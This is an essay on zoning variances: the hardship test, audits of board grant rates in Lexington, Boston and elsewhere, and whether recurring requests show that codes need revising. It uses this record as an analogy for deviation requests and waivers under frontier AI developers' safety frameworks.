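# Recurring deviation requests as evidence for revising AI safety frameworks

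## Background on zoning variances and AI safety frameworks

A zoning variance is permission for one property to depart from a zoning rule. American cities have issued variances since 1916, when New York adopted the country's first comprehensive zoning ordinance, and their designers intended them for unusual cases of hardship. A frontier safety framework, the first of which appeared in 2023, is a developer's published rules for assessing severe risks from its most capable AI models and for the safeguards those models need. Zoning boards have a century of experience with requests for exceptions and AI developers have almost none, so the zoning record is a sensible place to learn what it means when the same requests recur.

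Boston's zoning board constantly receives requests for variances and usually approves them. *Decoding Land Use Discretion* (Infranca, 2025) describes an earlier study by Infranca and Ronnie Farr of 177 variance cases in the city. The board decided 154 of the cases on the merits and granted 137. Lawyers who reviewed the board's work concluded in a 2020 memo to the city that development would probably stop if the board applied the legal standard faithfully.

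This could mean that Boston's code contains miscalibrated requirements, which the city could loosen or replace without raising risk above the level they were meant to secure. It could also mean that applicants are engaged in routine evasion, repeatedly using exceptions to avoid the cost of a requirement that the city still needs. Both could be true, for different rules in the same code.

### How zoning works

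Zoning divides a city into districts and sets rules for each on what buildings may be used for, how tall they may be, how much of the lot they may cover and how much open space must surround them. Most of the state laws that authorise zoning follow a model statute, the US Department of Commerce's *A Standard State Zoning Enabling Act* (1926), drafted by a committee that Herbert Hoover appointed when he was Secretary of Commerce. By 1925, 19 states had used earlier editions of it in whole or in part. The act let rules differ between districts but required them to be uniform for each class of building within a district. The drafters explained this requirement as notice to owners that the city would treat everyone in the same class alike.

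Uniform zoning rules fit some lots badly. New York's first zoning ordinance ran to about seven pages, for a city of more than five million people and nearly three hundred square miles. Owens and Brueggemann (2004) explain in *A Survey of Experience with Zoning Variances* that the city accepted that so short a text could not anticipate every odd parcel. It borrowed a remedy from its 1862 building code, which had let the Department of Buildings vary the code's provisions in special cases.

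The model act gave this job to a board of adjustment, which many cities call a zoning board of appeals. The board had five members, who served three-year terms, met in public and kept minutes showing how each voted. It could correct errors by the official who administered the code, decide special exceptions, and authorise variances. Four members had to agree before the board could grant anything. Any taxpayer or aggrieved person could challenge the decision in court within 30 days.

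### The hardship test

The variance clause, a single sentence, allows the board to grant a variance in "specific cases" where, "owing to special conditions", literal enforcement of the ordinance would cause "unnecessary hardship". The variance must not be contrary to the public interest, and the board must ensure that "the spirit of the ordinance shall be observed and substantial justice done". The drafters defined none of these terms, and courts have spent decades interpreting them. The resulting hardship test requires that special features of the property make strict application of the rule an unnecessary hardship.

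New York's highest court gave the best-known version of the unnecessary hardship test in *Otto v. Steinhilber* (1939), which required proof that the land could not yield a reasonable return under any use the zone allowed. Showing that a prohibited use would earn more is not enough. In *Discretionary Powers of the Board of Zoning Appeals*, a 1955 review of the case law, Reps describes a North Carolina owner who wanted a grocery store and gasoline station in a residential district. The court rejected the argument that the owner could earn more that way, because nobody had shown that the land was unfit for housing.

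Owners also cannot claim a hardship they created themselves. In a Kentucky case that Reps recounts, the owner of a milk-bottling plant had a permit to replace the roof, discovered that the wooden walls were unsound, and rebuilt them in brick without a permit. When the building inspector stopped the work, the owner pleaded hardship, and the court rejected the plea. The hardship must also come from the zoning rule itself. A Boston hotel company lost its variance for a parking lot because the real limit on the lot was a restriction in the deed.

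The special conditions requirement means that the owner's difficulty must arise from something peculiar to the property. Owens and Brueggemann cite a lakefront lot in New Hampshire where the required setbacks left a buildable area so oddly shaped that no functional house would fit. Variances exist for cases like this. By contrast, a New York owner wanted a commercial use in an undeveloped residential zone and complained of smells from an incinerator and a creek that served as a sewer outlet. The court sympathised but upheld the board's refusal because the smells affected a wide area, so any relief had to come from the legislature that created the zone.

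Reps calls this principle "of critical importance". A hardship that many owners share counts against a variance and in favour of changing the rule. So when a board receives a long run of similar requests from applicants who are truthful about their difficulties, those applicants should, under the law, be asking the body that can change the rule instead.

A variance must also respect the spirit of the ordinance, so even an owner with a real and unusual hardship cannot have one that defeats the rule's purpose. An Oklahoma court applied this requirement in 1983 to a carport that would have taken up an entire required side yard. Under *Otto*, the new use also must not alter the essential character of the locality.

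According to NCBarBlog's *The 100th Anniversary of the North Carolina Zoning Enabling Act*, North Carolina's current statute still requires that a zoning variance be based on an unnecessary hardship that is not self-created, conditions peculiar to the property, and consistency with the spirit of the regulation.

Courts have relaxed the strict "no reasonable use" standard mainly by separating two kinds of variance. A use variance lets an owner do something the district forbids, such as opening a shop among houses. An area variance, also called a dimensional variance, lets an owner depart from a required measurement, for example by building closer to the street than the setback allows, building on a smaller lot or putting up a taller sign. Starting in the 1950s, some courts kept the strict standard for use variances and applied an easier one to area variances, on the theory that a few feet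 of setback do less harm to the neighbours. Owens and Brueggemann point out that most state statutes offer no basis for this distinction. Some courts were stricter still and held that boards may not grant use variances at all.

New Hampshire's supreme court took a different approach in 2001. It told boards to consider, among other things, whether a restriction substantially serves the ordinance's purpose. That is close to asking whether the rule makes sense, at least for the lot under review.

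### Four ways to depart from a rule

Reps found that zoning boards often confused variances with special exceptions, and that courts occasionally did too.

| | Who decides | On what ground | Who benefits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variance | Board of adjustment | The hardship test | One property |
| Special exception | Usually the board of adjustment | Conditions that the code lists in advance | An applicant who meets the conditions |
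| Code revision | The local legislature, after a public hearing | Its judgement of the general welfare | Everyone under the rule |
| Unapproved violation | Nobody beforehand; officials and courts afterwards | None | The violator, until someone acts |

An applicant for a special exception does not have to show hardship. For example, the code might allow a nursery school in a residential district if it has enough parking and a fenced yard. The board only checks that the school meets those conditions, because the legislature has already decided that such schools belong there.

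The drafters of the model act noted that an owner who stood to make many thousands of dollars from a forbidden building would gladly pay a few hundred in fines. They therefore made violation a misdemeanor and also gave cities the power to stop construction and keep a building empty.

Zoning codes are slow to change by design. The Department of Commerce committee thought zoning that could not be changed would be a "strait-jacket", but it also wanted owners to be able to rely on the rules. A change to the text or the map required 15 days' notice and a hearing at which any citizen could speak. If the owners of 20 per cent of the affected land, or of the land just behind or opposite, signed a protest, the change needed the votes of three-quarters of all members of the legislature.

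These steps are the main reason a board that adjudicates may not legislate. A board that excuses everyone who asks has in effect changed the rule without the notice, the protest or the vote. Variances also do not appear on the zoning map, and Reps called the result "hidden zoning" because an ordinary resident could no longer tell which rules applied on the street. In the early 1930s, courts in Missouri, Illinois and Maryland took the objection to boards legislating far enough to hold that the variance power itself was an unconstitutional delegation of legislative authority. Most courts accepted the power but insisted on its limits.

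### Veiller, Bassett and the case for discretion

The committee that drafted the model act had argued about this. Lawrence Veiller, a housing expert, feared that a board with too much power would offend the principle of "government by law and not a government by men". Edward Bassett, the lawyer who had led the drafting of New York's 1916 ordinance, saw a greater danger in having no board. He thought "an occasional wrong decision" mattered less to the community than "the unrelieved arbitrariness of an iron-clad ordinance".

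Bassett's reasoning was partly defensive. Zoning was new, and a judge who saw it ruin one owner might strike down the whole ordinance. Infranca reports that Bassett also pointed to California, Oregon and Washington, whose enabling acts did not provide for boards of appeals. Those states dealt with hard cases by spot zoning, in which the legislature rezones one small parcel, so discretion lay with legislatures instead of boards. Courts did not review these spot-zoning decisions, and Bassett thought them prone to irrational results.

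The argument is good, but it depends on the word "occasional". By 1936 Bassett was complaining that boards often ignored the hardship rule and issued variances wherever they thought little harm would follow. In 1947 he wrote of "well-justified criticism all over the country", because boards were making changes "in the guise of variances". His example was a board that lets an owner in a one-family district turn a one-family house into a two-family house, which he considered equivalent to amending the ordinance. He added that a variance hearing usually draws few people, while a proposed change to the text draws many.

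By then Veiller's fear had largely come true, at least in cities where boards were granting more than half of the requests they heard. Bassett's complaint was about who had made the change, and it did not settle whether two-family houses belonged in those districts. A board can exceed its authority and still reach a result that the legislature should have reached itself.

### What a frontier safety framework contains

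By the end of 2025, twelve companies had published frontier safety frameworks, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. The frameworks differ considerably in coverage and precision, but most share an if-then structure. If a model has a certain dangerous capability, the developer must have certain protections in place before going further.

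The "if" in an if-then commitment is a capability threshold. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect in July, sets one for models that could significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use chemical or biological weapons with catastrophic potential. Nine of the twelve frameworks that METR compared have thresholds of this type. Biological weapons, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research are the most common subjects.

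The "then" is a set of required safeguards. Some protect the model's weights, the learned numbers a thief would need to run the model. Others govern deployment, such as automated filters that block dangerous requests. *Implementing Frontier AI Frameworks*, a report by the Frontier Model Forum (an industry body whose members include Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI), describes a further threshold for the risk that remains once the safeguards are working. A developer that cannot reduce the risk below this threshold is supposed to hold back. Nine of the twelve frameworks state conditions for halting deployment, and eight state conditions for halting development.

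Evaluations, which test what a model can do, connect the two halves. A careless evaluation can give false reassurance, because a model that performs poorly under weak prompting may do much better for a determined user. Seven frameworks therefore commit the developer to drawing out a model's full capabilities during testing, and nine specify when or how often to test.

At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer then decide whether the results are good enough. If their case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that other developers are creating similar risks anyway, the board of directors and the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust must also approve it.

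All twelve frameworks also provide for their own revision. Under Anthropic's clause, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, the board approves them after consulting the trust, and the company publishes the new text with a log of what changed.

A *deviation request* is a request, made in advance, to be excused from a stated requirement. For example, a product team might ask to release a model before a required evaluation is complete. If the regulator or the programme in charge approves, the approval is a *waiver*, the counterpart of a zoning variance. If the team releases the model without approval, that is *noncompliance*, even if someone later decides that the release did no harm. If the company rewrites the requirement so that no model needs the evaluation before release, that is the counterpart of a city revising its zoning code.

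Special exceptions also have a counterpart in AI safety frameworks. Anthropic's safeguards against weapons misuse include access controls that can exempt vetted, trusted users from the automated filters. The policy provides for these exemptions in advance.

The same policy has no procedure for advance waivers. Its reporting procedures all apply after the fact. Staff can report suspected noncompliance, anonymously if they wish, and the board hears about such reports every quarter. If the company's practices depart from the safeguards described in a published risk report, it commits to tracking and disclosing notable departures, generally in a later report. The Responsible Scaling Officer also makes "judgment calls on policy interpretation and application", and so could settle by interpretation a question that a city would have to treat as a variance application. Such a company would have to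 start recording deviation requests before anyone could count them.

### Limits of the comparison

Zoning divides its work among people with different interests. A legislature writes the code, an official applies it, a board hears requests for variances, a court reviews the board's decisions, and neighbours can attend hearings and object. An AI developer may write, apply and revise its own rules. In its public record of policy versions, for instance, Anthropic (2026) admits that it missed some requirements and explains how it then amended them. This disclosure is useful, but no outside party had to agree to the amendments. A company in this position needs waivers less than a property owner does, because it can change the rule instead. An absence of requests would therefore be poor evidence that a framework fits well.

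AI safety frameworks also provide few comparable cases. The Boston study alone covered 177 cases under one city's code. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research group GovAI, counts 11 companies that followed Anthropic in adopting a framework, and each wrote its own. Two developers that seek relief from an evaluation deadline may therefore be subject to quite different deadlines. Requests from many teams inside one company would be easier to compare, though those teams share an employer and its commercial pressures.

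Some parts of the hardship test apply to AI better than others. A requirement might fit one unusual model badly, just as a setback rule might fit an unusual lot badly. But a developer's most likely complaint is that rivals are moving faster, a hardship common to the whole field. By the logic of the zoning cases, that could be a reason to reconsider the rule for all companies, but never to waive it for one.

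The largest difference is the stakes. Bassett could accept an occasional wrong decision because a bad variance deprives a neighbourhood of some light, quiet or parking, and people can see the damage accumulate. The harms that frameworks address, as the Frontier Model Forum describes them, could hurt very many people or cost tens of billions of dollars, might be irreversible, and typically come without adequate warning. A single bad waiver could outweigh the benefit of all the good ones, and a hundred waivers without an accident would be weak evidence of safety, because accidents would be rare anyway.

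Yet the same conditions make good rules hard to write. Developers set thresholds for capabilities that do not exist yet, using limited evidence and mostly qualitative risk estimates. Anthropic now considers fixed lists of controls for future models "overly rigid" and asks for arguments about safety instead. Frameworks are probably more likely than zoning codes to contain miscalibrated requirements, and loosening one by mistake could do far more harm.

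## What audits of zoning board decisions found

The earliest evidence on how boards used the variance power is simple counts, which Reps gathered from a 1938 bulletin of the American Society of Planning Officials and a 1946 survey of twenty cities.

| City | Period | Requests | Granted | Share granted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cincinnati | 1926–37 | 1,940 | 1,493 | 77% |
| Cleveland | 1929–37 | 2,307 | 1,289 | 56% |
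| Denver | 1925–37 | 1,516 | 893 | 59% |
| Philadelphia | 1933–37 | 4,800 | 4,000 | 83% |
| Austin | 1946 | 358 | 240 | 67% |
| Milwaukee | 1946 | 163 | 121 | 74% |
| Pasadena | 1946 | 586 | 475 | 81% |
| Rochester | 1946 | 325 | 230 | 71% |

Every board in the table granted more than half of the requests. The Philadelphia figures cover all the cases that came before the board, so they may include some special exceptions. Reps considered numbers like these grounds for suspicion but not proof of improper action. He was right to be cautious, because the grant rate, meaning the share of decided requests that a board approves, will be high if the board ignores the hardship test or if it applies the test faithfully and most of its applicants own steep or misshapen lots. Someone has to read the case files to find out which explanation is correct.

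### The Lexington audit

Dukeminier and Stapleton (1962), in *The Zoning Board of Adjustment*, read the records of about 167 cases that came before one board from January 1960 to May 1961. The board served about 182,000 people in Lexington and Fayette County, Kentucky. Its five unpaid members met one afternoon a month and usually heard ten to twelve cases. Before each hearing, a planning commission staff member inspected the property and wrote a report with a recommendation, so Dukeminier and Stapleton could compare the owner's petition, the planner's report and the minutes.

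They checked the cases against the hardship test as the Kentucky courts and the local ordinance defined it, which included the strict "no reasonable use" standard. To address recurring requests, the ordinance also required the board to find, before granting any variance, that the owner's situation was not "of so typical or recurrent a nature" that a general regulation could deal with it.

The largest group of requests was for area variances, mostly from the rules on side yards, setbacks, lot sizes and parking. The board granted 44 of 51, or 86 per cent. The article's figure of 88 per cent is a share of the 50 cases in which the requests arose. The owner had met the legal test in at most 20 of the requests, or about 40 per cent. Owners argued that the lot was unusual, and offered evidence for it, in no more than a dozen petitions. In about half, they pointed to nearby buildings that already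 broke the rule. In others, they said that the family needed more room or that business was booming.

If at most 20 requests qualified and the board granted 44, then at least 24 of the grants, more than half, had no adequate legal basis on the record. The grant rate alone could not show this because, as Dukeminier and Stapleton acknowledge, even a rate of 88 per cent would have been justified if every successful applicant had met the test. Comparing each grant with a fixed standard removes most of the uncertainty about how strong the applicants were as a group.

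The planners' recommendations provide a partial check on this reading of the files. They recommended granting 20 of the 51 requests, though not necessarily the same 20. Of the twelve requests for use variances, the board granted three as such, and the planners opposed all three. One of the three allowed a filling station in a residential district after the planning commission had refused to rezone the land.

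In another of the three, the board let a business build a car park for employees in a residential district, after earlier refusing one for customers. Dukeminier and Stapleton could see a sensible reason for the distinction, because customers' cars come and go all day. But the planning commission had not written it into the ordinance, and the owner had not shown any hardship. The grant was therefore unlawful, though it may have been good planning. Likewise, the 24 unsupported area variances were outside the board's authority, but they did not necessarily harm neighbourhoods or result from bad rules.

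The files also contained inconsistencies that no view of the rules could explain. Four owners asked to keep carports that they had built without permits, too close to the side boundary, and nothing in the record distinguished their lots. The board approved the first request in April 1960. In May it ordered the owner of a carport two doors away to tear it down. It refused the third request. It also refused the fourth at first, but later let the carport stay as "a temporary use".

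Owners fairly often broke a rule before asking for an exception, and the board usually granted it. Twelve of the area variance cases and eleven of the sign cases began this way, and the board approved nine of each.

### Signs in Lexington

Dukeminier and Stapleton treated advertising signs separately, to show how a board can rewrite an ordinance and bring its enforcement close to collapse. From January to September 1960 the board received 14 requests for sign variances and granted three. Then a new member replaced one who had left. Over the following months the board received 28 requests, including four to reverse earlier refusals, and eventually granted 26, or 93 per cent. The planners had supported three of the 28. None of the 28 petitions tried to show that the owner met every part of the test.

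The grant rate probably jumped because the board's membership changed. A grant rate can therefore reflect who is deciding much more than it reflects the rule itself. Someone who saw only the earlier figure might conclude that the sign rules were fine, and someone who saw only the later one might conclude that they were unworkable.

One defensible variance can lead to many others, as happened with filling station signs. The ordinance required these signs to stand at least 12 feet from the lot line. In 1954 the board let Standard Oil put one two feet from the line beside a new ring road. Only the far carriageway was finished, so the sign would still be 42 feet from the pavement. The planning director recommended requiring the company to comply once the road was complete, but the board ignored that advice. It then granted all 21 similar requests it heard, though only two involved the same circumstances.

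By 1960 Standard Oil's lawyer was arguing that the board's habit had become a "rule of property" that owners could rely on. The board announced, as it had a year earlier, that it would enforce the ordinance from then on. It then granted all nine of the additional requests for filling station signs that it received during the rest of the study period.

Something similar happened on a smaller scale at a shopping centre called Gardenside, where the code required signs to lie flat against the wall. The board let a pharmacy put a revolving neon mortar and pestle on top of the canopy, then refused a second shop's request by three votes to two. The centre's owner applied on behalf of every shop, and the board agreed. Dukeminier and Stapleton point out that the board had by then in effect amended the ordinance for the whole centre. Some of the later requests in Lexington were made only because the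 board had granted earlier ones, so the number of requests was not independent evidence that the sign rules were too strict.

### From boilerplate to Colorado

Dukeminier and Stapleton studied only the Lexington board and did not claim that it was typical. They quoted an estimate by Walter Blucher, an experienced observer of planning administration, that half of all board rulings in the United States were probably illegal. Shapiro (1969) repeats the figure in *The Zoning Variance Power*. It was an informed guess, but the Lexington area variances come close to it, with at least 24 unsupported grants in 51 decisions.

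Other studies from the 1960s found the same pattern but measured it less exactly. Infranca cites work on Syracuse, Maine, and Alameda County, California. According to David Gregory's Maine study, boards weighed the harm to the applicant against the harm to the neighbours instead of applying the test, so they never considered whether the applicant qualified for a variance.

Shapiro wrote mainly about Boston and Baltimore, and about how variances in practice differed from variances in theory. He thought boards often decided on improper grounds and were granting a great many illegal variances. Part of his evidence was that their written decisions rarely made specific findings tied to the legal standard and generally supported grants with boilerplate. This is a problem for auditors as well as courts, because a decision that recites the statutory words looks compliant but may contain nothing about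 the lot. Boston had adopted a new zoning code in 1965, partly to reform its variance practice. The code listed five conditions, including one that the variance be the smallest that would solve the problem. Shapiro hoped Boston's experience with the code would help cities such as Baltimore that were considering new ordinances.

*Rural Land Use Regulation in Iowa* (Bornong and Peyton, 1983) combined county boards' minutes with questionnaires to board members and zoning administrators. Over two years, the boards approved 27 of 29 variance requests involving mobile homes. Yet nearly a third of the administrators who replied said their county had adopted zoning mainly to control mobile homes.

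The Iowa boards often acted out of sympathy. They never refused an applicant who claimed a medical need, although the law does not treat an owner's health as a hardship of the land. One woman received permission to run a beauty parlour at home because she was on a restricted diet. In Muscatine County, the board let a young man put a mobile home on his parents' farm in order to keep young men in farming, even though a board member said "we don't have a hardship here". Bornong and Peyton objected that the elected supervisors could have authorised such cases in advance as special exceptions, as Muscatine County had already done for the care of people with severe disabilities.

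Board members in Iowa also said that they gave earlier variances in an area more weight than any other factor except the loss of prime farmland. Yet most counties relied on the memory of the members or the zoning administrator for those earlier decisions.

Randall Sampson's 2007 study of three boards in the Denver area is harder to dismiss because the records were informative and fairly complete, unlike Lexington's. As Infranca reports, Sampson examined area variances from the early 2000s and still concluded that the boards, "to a sizable degree", did not follow the legal standard, at least when they granted a variance. They were lax about making applicants substantiate their claims.

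Sampson also reviewed fourteen earlier studies, many covering several places, and found grant rates from 30 to 100 per cent. This range is too wide to support any general claim about how boards behave, and part of it probably reflects different ways of counting. The Municipal Art Society of New York, a civic group, reported in 2005 that New York City's board granted 93 per cent of the variance applications it decided on the merits. That figure excludes the many applications in New York that never reach a decision.

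### Boston

Infranca and Farr, in *Variances*, applied the method to Boston in 2023 and compared the city with neighbouring Cambridge, Brookline and Somerville. In their sample of 177 Boston cases, the board approved 89 per cent of those it decided. They also examined the reasons the board gave and who had supported or opposed each request.

Few if any of the 177 decisions discussed whether the applicant's hardship was unique or substantial. Infranca and Farr concluded that the results in Boston depended instead on board members' wish to help individual applicants, their willingness to allow buildings that suited the neighbourhood, and their own policy preferences. Decisions in Somerville had more substance.

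Missing findings matter more in Boston than they would in some cities because the code's variance test, which the Massachusetts Appeals Court (2017) quoted, requires a substantial hardship "fully described in the findings". According to the Boston Zoning Board of Appeal's *ZBA Rules and Regulations* (2026), the state act that created the board empowers it to make findings as well as to grant or deny appeals. A Boston variance without a described hardship therefore falls short of the code even if the applicant had an excellent case. This makes the Boston result well supported but narrower than Lexington's. It shows that the board skipped the required reasoning but, unlike the Lexington audit, does not estimate how many applicants would have passed.

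Opposition made little visible difference. Writing in CommonWealth Beacon, Infranca reported that the board granted relief in 11 of the 12 cases where the study found opposition from neighbours and no support. A city councillor had opposed seven of these requests, but the mayor's Office of Neighborhood Services supported all seven and the board approved them unanimously. Twelve cases are too few for a precise rate, but 11 of 12 is no lower than the rate for the whole sample. The mayor's support seems to have mattered more than the neighbours' objections. This fits a board making policy in agreement with city hall better than one weighing evidence about individual lots.

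In the 2020 memo, Victor Baltera and Patrick Dinardo of the law firm Sullivan & Worcester had already warned Boston's corporation counsel, the city's chief legal office, that development would probably stop if the board applied the law faithfully.

Nobody has tested the memo's prediction. Owners might have redesigned their projects to comply, or the city might have changed the code. But if the prediction is even roughly right, it is stronger evidence of miscalibrated requirements than any grant rate, since a city is unlikely to have meant its zoning code to prevent nearly all new building. The warning concerns the code as a whole, though, so it doesn't show which requirements the city could safely loosen and which its residents still need.

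Infranca concludes from the same memo that forcing a city's board to obey the law could block housing the city needs, unless the city also makes it easier to build without special permission. People who agree on every figure in the Boston study could still disagree about what the board should do next, depending on whether they care most about following the law or about housing.

### How many people ask

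Boston stands out more for the number of requests it receives than for the share it grants. Infranca collected application numbers from the largest American cities that have zoning, many of them through formal records requests. Some of the 2019 figures follow, with shares calculated from all applications, including those that owners withdrew.

| City | Applications | Granted | Share of applications granted |
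|---|---|---|---|
| Boston | 1,096 | 948 | 86% |
| Chicago | 505 | 357 | 71% |
| San Francisco | 170 | 101 | 59% |
| Los Angeles | 82 | 65 | 79% |
| New York | 34 | 19 | 56% |
| San Diego | 3 | 3 | 100% |

Philadelphia averaged about 950 applications a year between 2012 and 2017 and granted 84 to 92 per cent of them each year. It has no comparable figure for 2019.

Boston received several hundred times as many applications per resident as New York, which has about 13 times Boston's population and more than six times its land. San Diego granted the highest share of applications in the table, but only three owners applied. Its zoning would therefore rank as the most in need of exceptions by share granted and the least by number of applications.

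Much of the difference comes from what each city lets people build by right, meaning with an ordinary permit and no discretionary approval. Most new development in New York conforms to the existing zoning. Developers in Seattle can put up buildings of 400 or more homes by right in designated areas. In Boston, little can go ahead without special relief. A high volume of requests is therefore a sign that a city's zoning code no longer matches what gets built there, and Boston and Philadelphia stand out on this measure.

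The number of variances is also an imperfect measure. In some cities, owners can get around a rule without a variance. Large projects in San Francisco rarely need one, because the city often rezones for a single project and a state law relaxes local limits on buildings that include affordable homes. A low count there reflects these alternatives as much as the code. Cities also count variances differently. San Antonio combines them with special exceptions, and a single Boston application often asks for several variances, which the board tends to grant or refuse together. Infranca notes that nobody has worked out how variance numbers relate to other forms of relief or to the age of a city's code.

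### Owens's defence of the boards

David Owens, a professor of public law at the University of North Carolina, thinks the critics are partly out of date. According to Infranca's summary of Owens's 2004 article, much of the criticism describes mid-century zoning, and the case law, ordinances and boards have all matured since then. Boards are now an established part of local government, with the experience and education that tend to come with that.

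He had grounds for saying so. In their survey of North Carolina cities and counties, published the same year, Owens and Brueggemann asked how boards gather evidence, how long hearings last, whether boards make findings, what staff recommend, and how often neighbours and lawyers turn up. State law there often required four-fifths of the board to agree before it could grant a variance. In Lexington, by contrast, the board at its worst approved plans drawn up by a member's firm, with that member voting.

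Some courts had also relaxed the test for area variances, so a side-yard variance that was unlawful in 1960 might be lawful in some states today. Part of the old gap between law and practice could have closed without any change in how boards decided cases.

But a survey of officials is better evidence about procedure than about the merits of cases. A zoning administrator's report that the board makes findings can be accurate without showing whether a particular owner had a hardship. Owens and Brueggemann themselves say that few requests would meet the strictest version of the test, and that boards routinely approve variances that fall short of it.

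High grant rates have persisted, including in Owens's state. In 2019 Charlotte granted 65 of the 67 requests it decided, though that total includes small departures that a zoning administrator can approve alone. A figure like Charlotte's is compatible with both Owens's account and the critics', because a professional staff that warns hopeless applicants before the hearing would push the grant rate up.

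The audits of files are a fairer test, and they support only part of Owens's defence. Sampson agreed with him that records had improved, but found that the Colorado boards with better records still departed from the standard when they approved requests. In Boston, the records themselves still lagged. Experience and training have probably made hearings more orderly and consistent, but there is much less evidence that they have led boards to refuse applicants who do not qualify.

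### What a grant rate leaves out

A board can decide only the requests that reach it, and several things can change or stop a request before then. Boston's neighbourhood associations, for example, review proposals and often suggest changes. Staff discourage some applicants. Others withdraw when they sense that they will lose, and Infranca's figures show that these withdrawals matter.

| | Applications | Decided | Granted | Grant rate | Share of all applications |
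|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charlotte, 2019 | 99 | 67 | 65 | 97% | 66% |
| New York, 2019 | 34 | 20 | 19 | 95% | 56% |
| Boston, study sample | 177 | 154 | 137 | 89% | 77% |
| Austin, 2019–20 | 109 | 40 | 34 | 85% | 31% |

Approval rates depend on whether withdrawn and postponed applications are counted. Austin's board approved 85 per cent of the requests it decided but 31 per cent of those it received, because 69 applications were withdrawn or postponed. Infranca's own table gives New York an approval rate of 56 per cent, in a year when the city's board refused one applicant and 14 withdrew. The difference between that rate and the Municipal Art Society's 93 per cent therefore does not by itself show that the city had become far stricter.

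Owners who never apply are harder to count, but they matter because a board's reputation affects who applies, and who applies affects its grant rate. Suppose two cities each have 100 owners who would like a variance, of whom 20 have a real hardship. In the first, the board is known to be strict, so only those 20 apply, and it grants 19. In the second, the board is known to be easy, so all 100 apply, and it grants 95. Both boards have a grant rate of 95 per cent, even though the first is applying the law and the second has largely stopped applying it.

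The figures also do not include the number of owners who faced the same rules and complied. Lexington's board granted 44 area variances in 17 months. If 50 owners built under those rules in that period, the rules fit the city poorly. If 5,000 did, the rules worked for nearly everyone, and the 44 were a small group who preferred not to follow them. Dukeminier and Stapleton worked from the board's files, which do not record owners who comply.

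A count of requests also misses people who break the rule without asking. When a billboard company applied to the Lexington board for two new signs, the building inspector testified that the company had already put up 47 illegally. A count of requests would include the two new signs but not the 47. Where enforcement is weak, there can be few requests even though hardly anyone obeys the rule.

Infranca found that many cities do not track variance applications at all. Philadelphia once published annual totals but now keeps its records case by case and cannot sort them by outcome. Its older report was more useful than most because it separated requests by type, and a total alone does not show which rules owners object to. About 73 per cent of the requests were for use variances, which indicates that owners there objected more to limits on what they could do on their land than to limits on how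 close to the boundary they could do it.

Audits of files avoid some of these problems, but they depend on what somebody wrote down. The Lexington minutes usually gave each case a short paragraph and seldom recorded the board's reasons, so an owner might have proved a hardship at the hearing without the minutes showing it. Dukeminier and Stapleton doubted that this had happened in many cases, because they and their students had been attending hearings for about five years. They also resolved doubtful points of law in the board's favour, so their estimate of 24 unsupported grants is more likely to be low than high.

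Few other auditors have been able to watch the hearings for so long. An auditor who has only the written file must decide whether a file that doesn't mention hardship means the owner had none or the secretary didn't record it, and whether a sentence copied from the statute counts as a finding. Two careful lawyers could decide differently and report quite different compliance rates for the same board.

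## Whether repeated variances lead cities to change their codes

Zoning lawyers have long held that when many owners need the same relief, their problem is general and calls for legislation. In a 1931 article that Infranca quotes, C.J.S. Williamson complained that growing western cities let individual adjustments "creep in" without surveying the changed conditions that warranted a new zoning map. Bassett made much the same complaint in 1947 about boards that allowed two-family houses.

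Shapiro gives the example of an owner in a residential district who wants to put up a two-storey business building because the soil makes it impractical to build the apartments that the code allows. If only that lot has bad soil, the owner may have a hardship. If the whole district has it, the board should refuse the variance, and the city should revise the rules for the district.

Refusing a variance for one lot protects neighbours on the same soil who did not apply, because granting it would give the owner a privilege they lack. In a 1950 passage that Shapiro quotes, Maryland's highest court said that if one ill-advised variance could justify another, "the general regulation eventually would be nullified", and that only the legislature could annul zoning. Randall Sampson, whom Infranca quotes, made a similar objection to variances justified by nearby buildings that already break the rule,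 saying that they speed up the rule's erosion.

Some codes turn this argument into a rule. A Virginia ordinance, reproduced in Zoneomics' *Provisions for Appeal*, forbids a variance if the owner's situation is so "general or recurring" that an amendment would be reasonably practicable. Lexington's ordinance had nearly the same clause, but its board still granted most requests for area variances. One reason may be that these clauses require a board to refuse the variance but don't require anyone to draft the amendment. A board member who follows the clause has to vote against the owner and hope that the legislature amends the code.

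A city can also respond without loosening the rule for everyone. Infranca suggests that a city could turn a variance its board keeps granting into a special exception. Owners then wouldn't have to plead a hardship that may not exist. Brookline, Massachusetts, already handles some departures from its setback rules this way.

All of this concerns what cities should do when they keep getting the same variance requests, but there is much less evidence about what they actually do.

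### Rules that call for a hearing

The argument for legislating assumes that a zoning rule describes what the city wants built. But in Steele's (1986) account in *Participation and Rules*, rules serve as much to identify situations and start a local political process as to set norms for officials to enforce. A side-yard rule would then be partly a way to identify projects that neighbours may want to discuss.

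Steele studied the zoning board of Evanston, Illinois, by coding the file of every third case from 1948 to 1983, including staff reports, letters and verbatim hearing transcripts. Most requests were for minor variances, and the board usually granted them unless somebody local objected. Its approval rate varied with how badly a proposal clashed with existing buildings nearby, particularly in areas of single-family houses. In 1990, Lea VanderVelde called zoning boards "an increasingly important forum for public debate", a phrase Infranca quotes.

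If Steele is right, a high grant rate can be healthy. Suppose a side-yard rule requires hearings for 100 projects, and 90 are approved without complaint. The rule was still useful if the other ten deserved debate. It becomes a candidate for amendment when the hearings stop revealing problems. If nobody ever objects to a porch two feet too close to the boundary, the hearing takes up the owner's time and protects no one. Routine grants like these should create pressure to amend the rule, since the owner, the staff and the board would all be glad to skip the hearing.

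The weak point is that an absence of protesters doesn't show that a rule has stopped mattering to the neighbours. A senior official of Baltimore's board told Shapiro that the presence of protesters was what most often made the board follow the law, which fits Steele's account well. But Shapiro estimated that protesters came to only about 3 per cent of Boston's hearings. The Boston board met on Wednesdays, and Shapiro doubted that employers would give people time off to attend.

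Steele's account also helps explain why reform is difficult even when a rule catches mostly harmless projects. Critics had called for abolishing zoning boards, but the boards remained popular. Steele thinks this is because they settle disputes and help hold communities together. If a code allowed the same projects by right, residents would lose the hearing. Infranca and Farr warn that reformers in cities that depend on variances will have to find another way to give residents a say.

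### How variances take the pressure off

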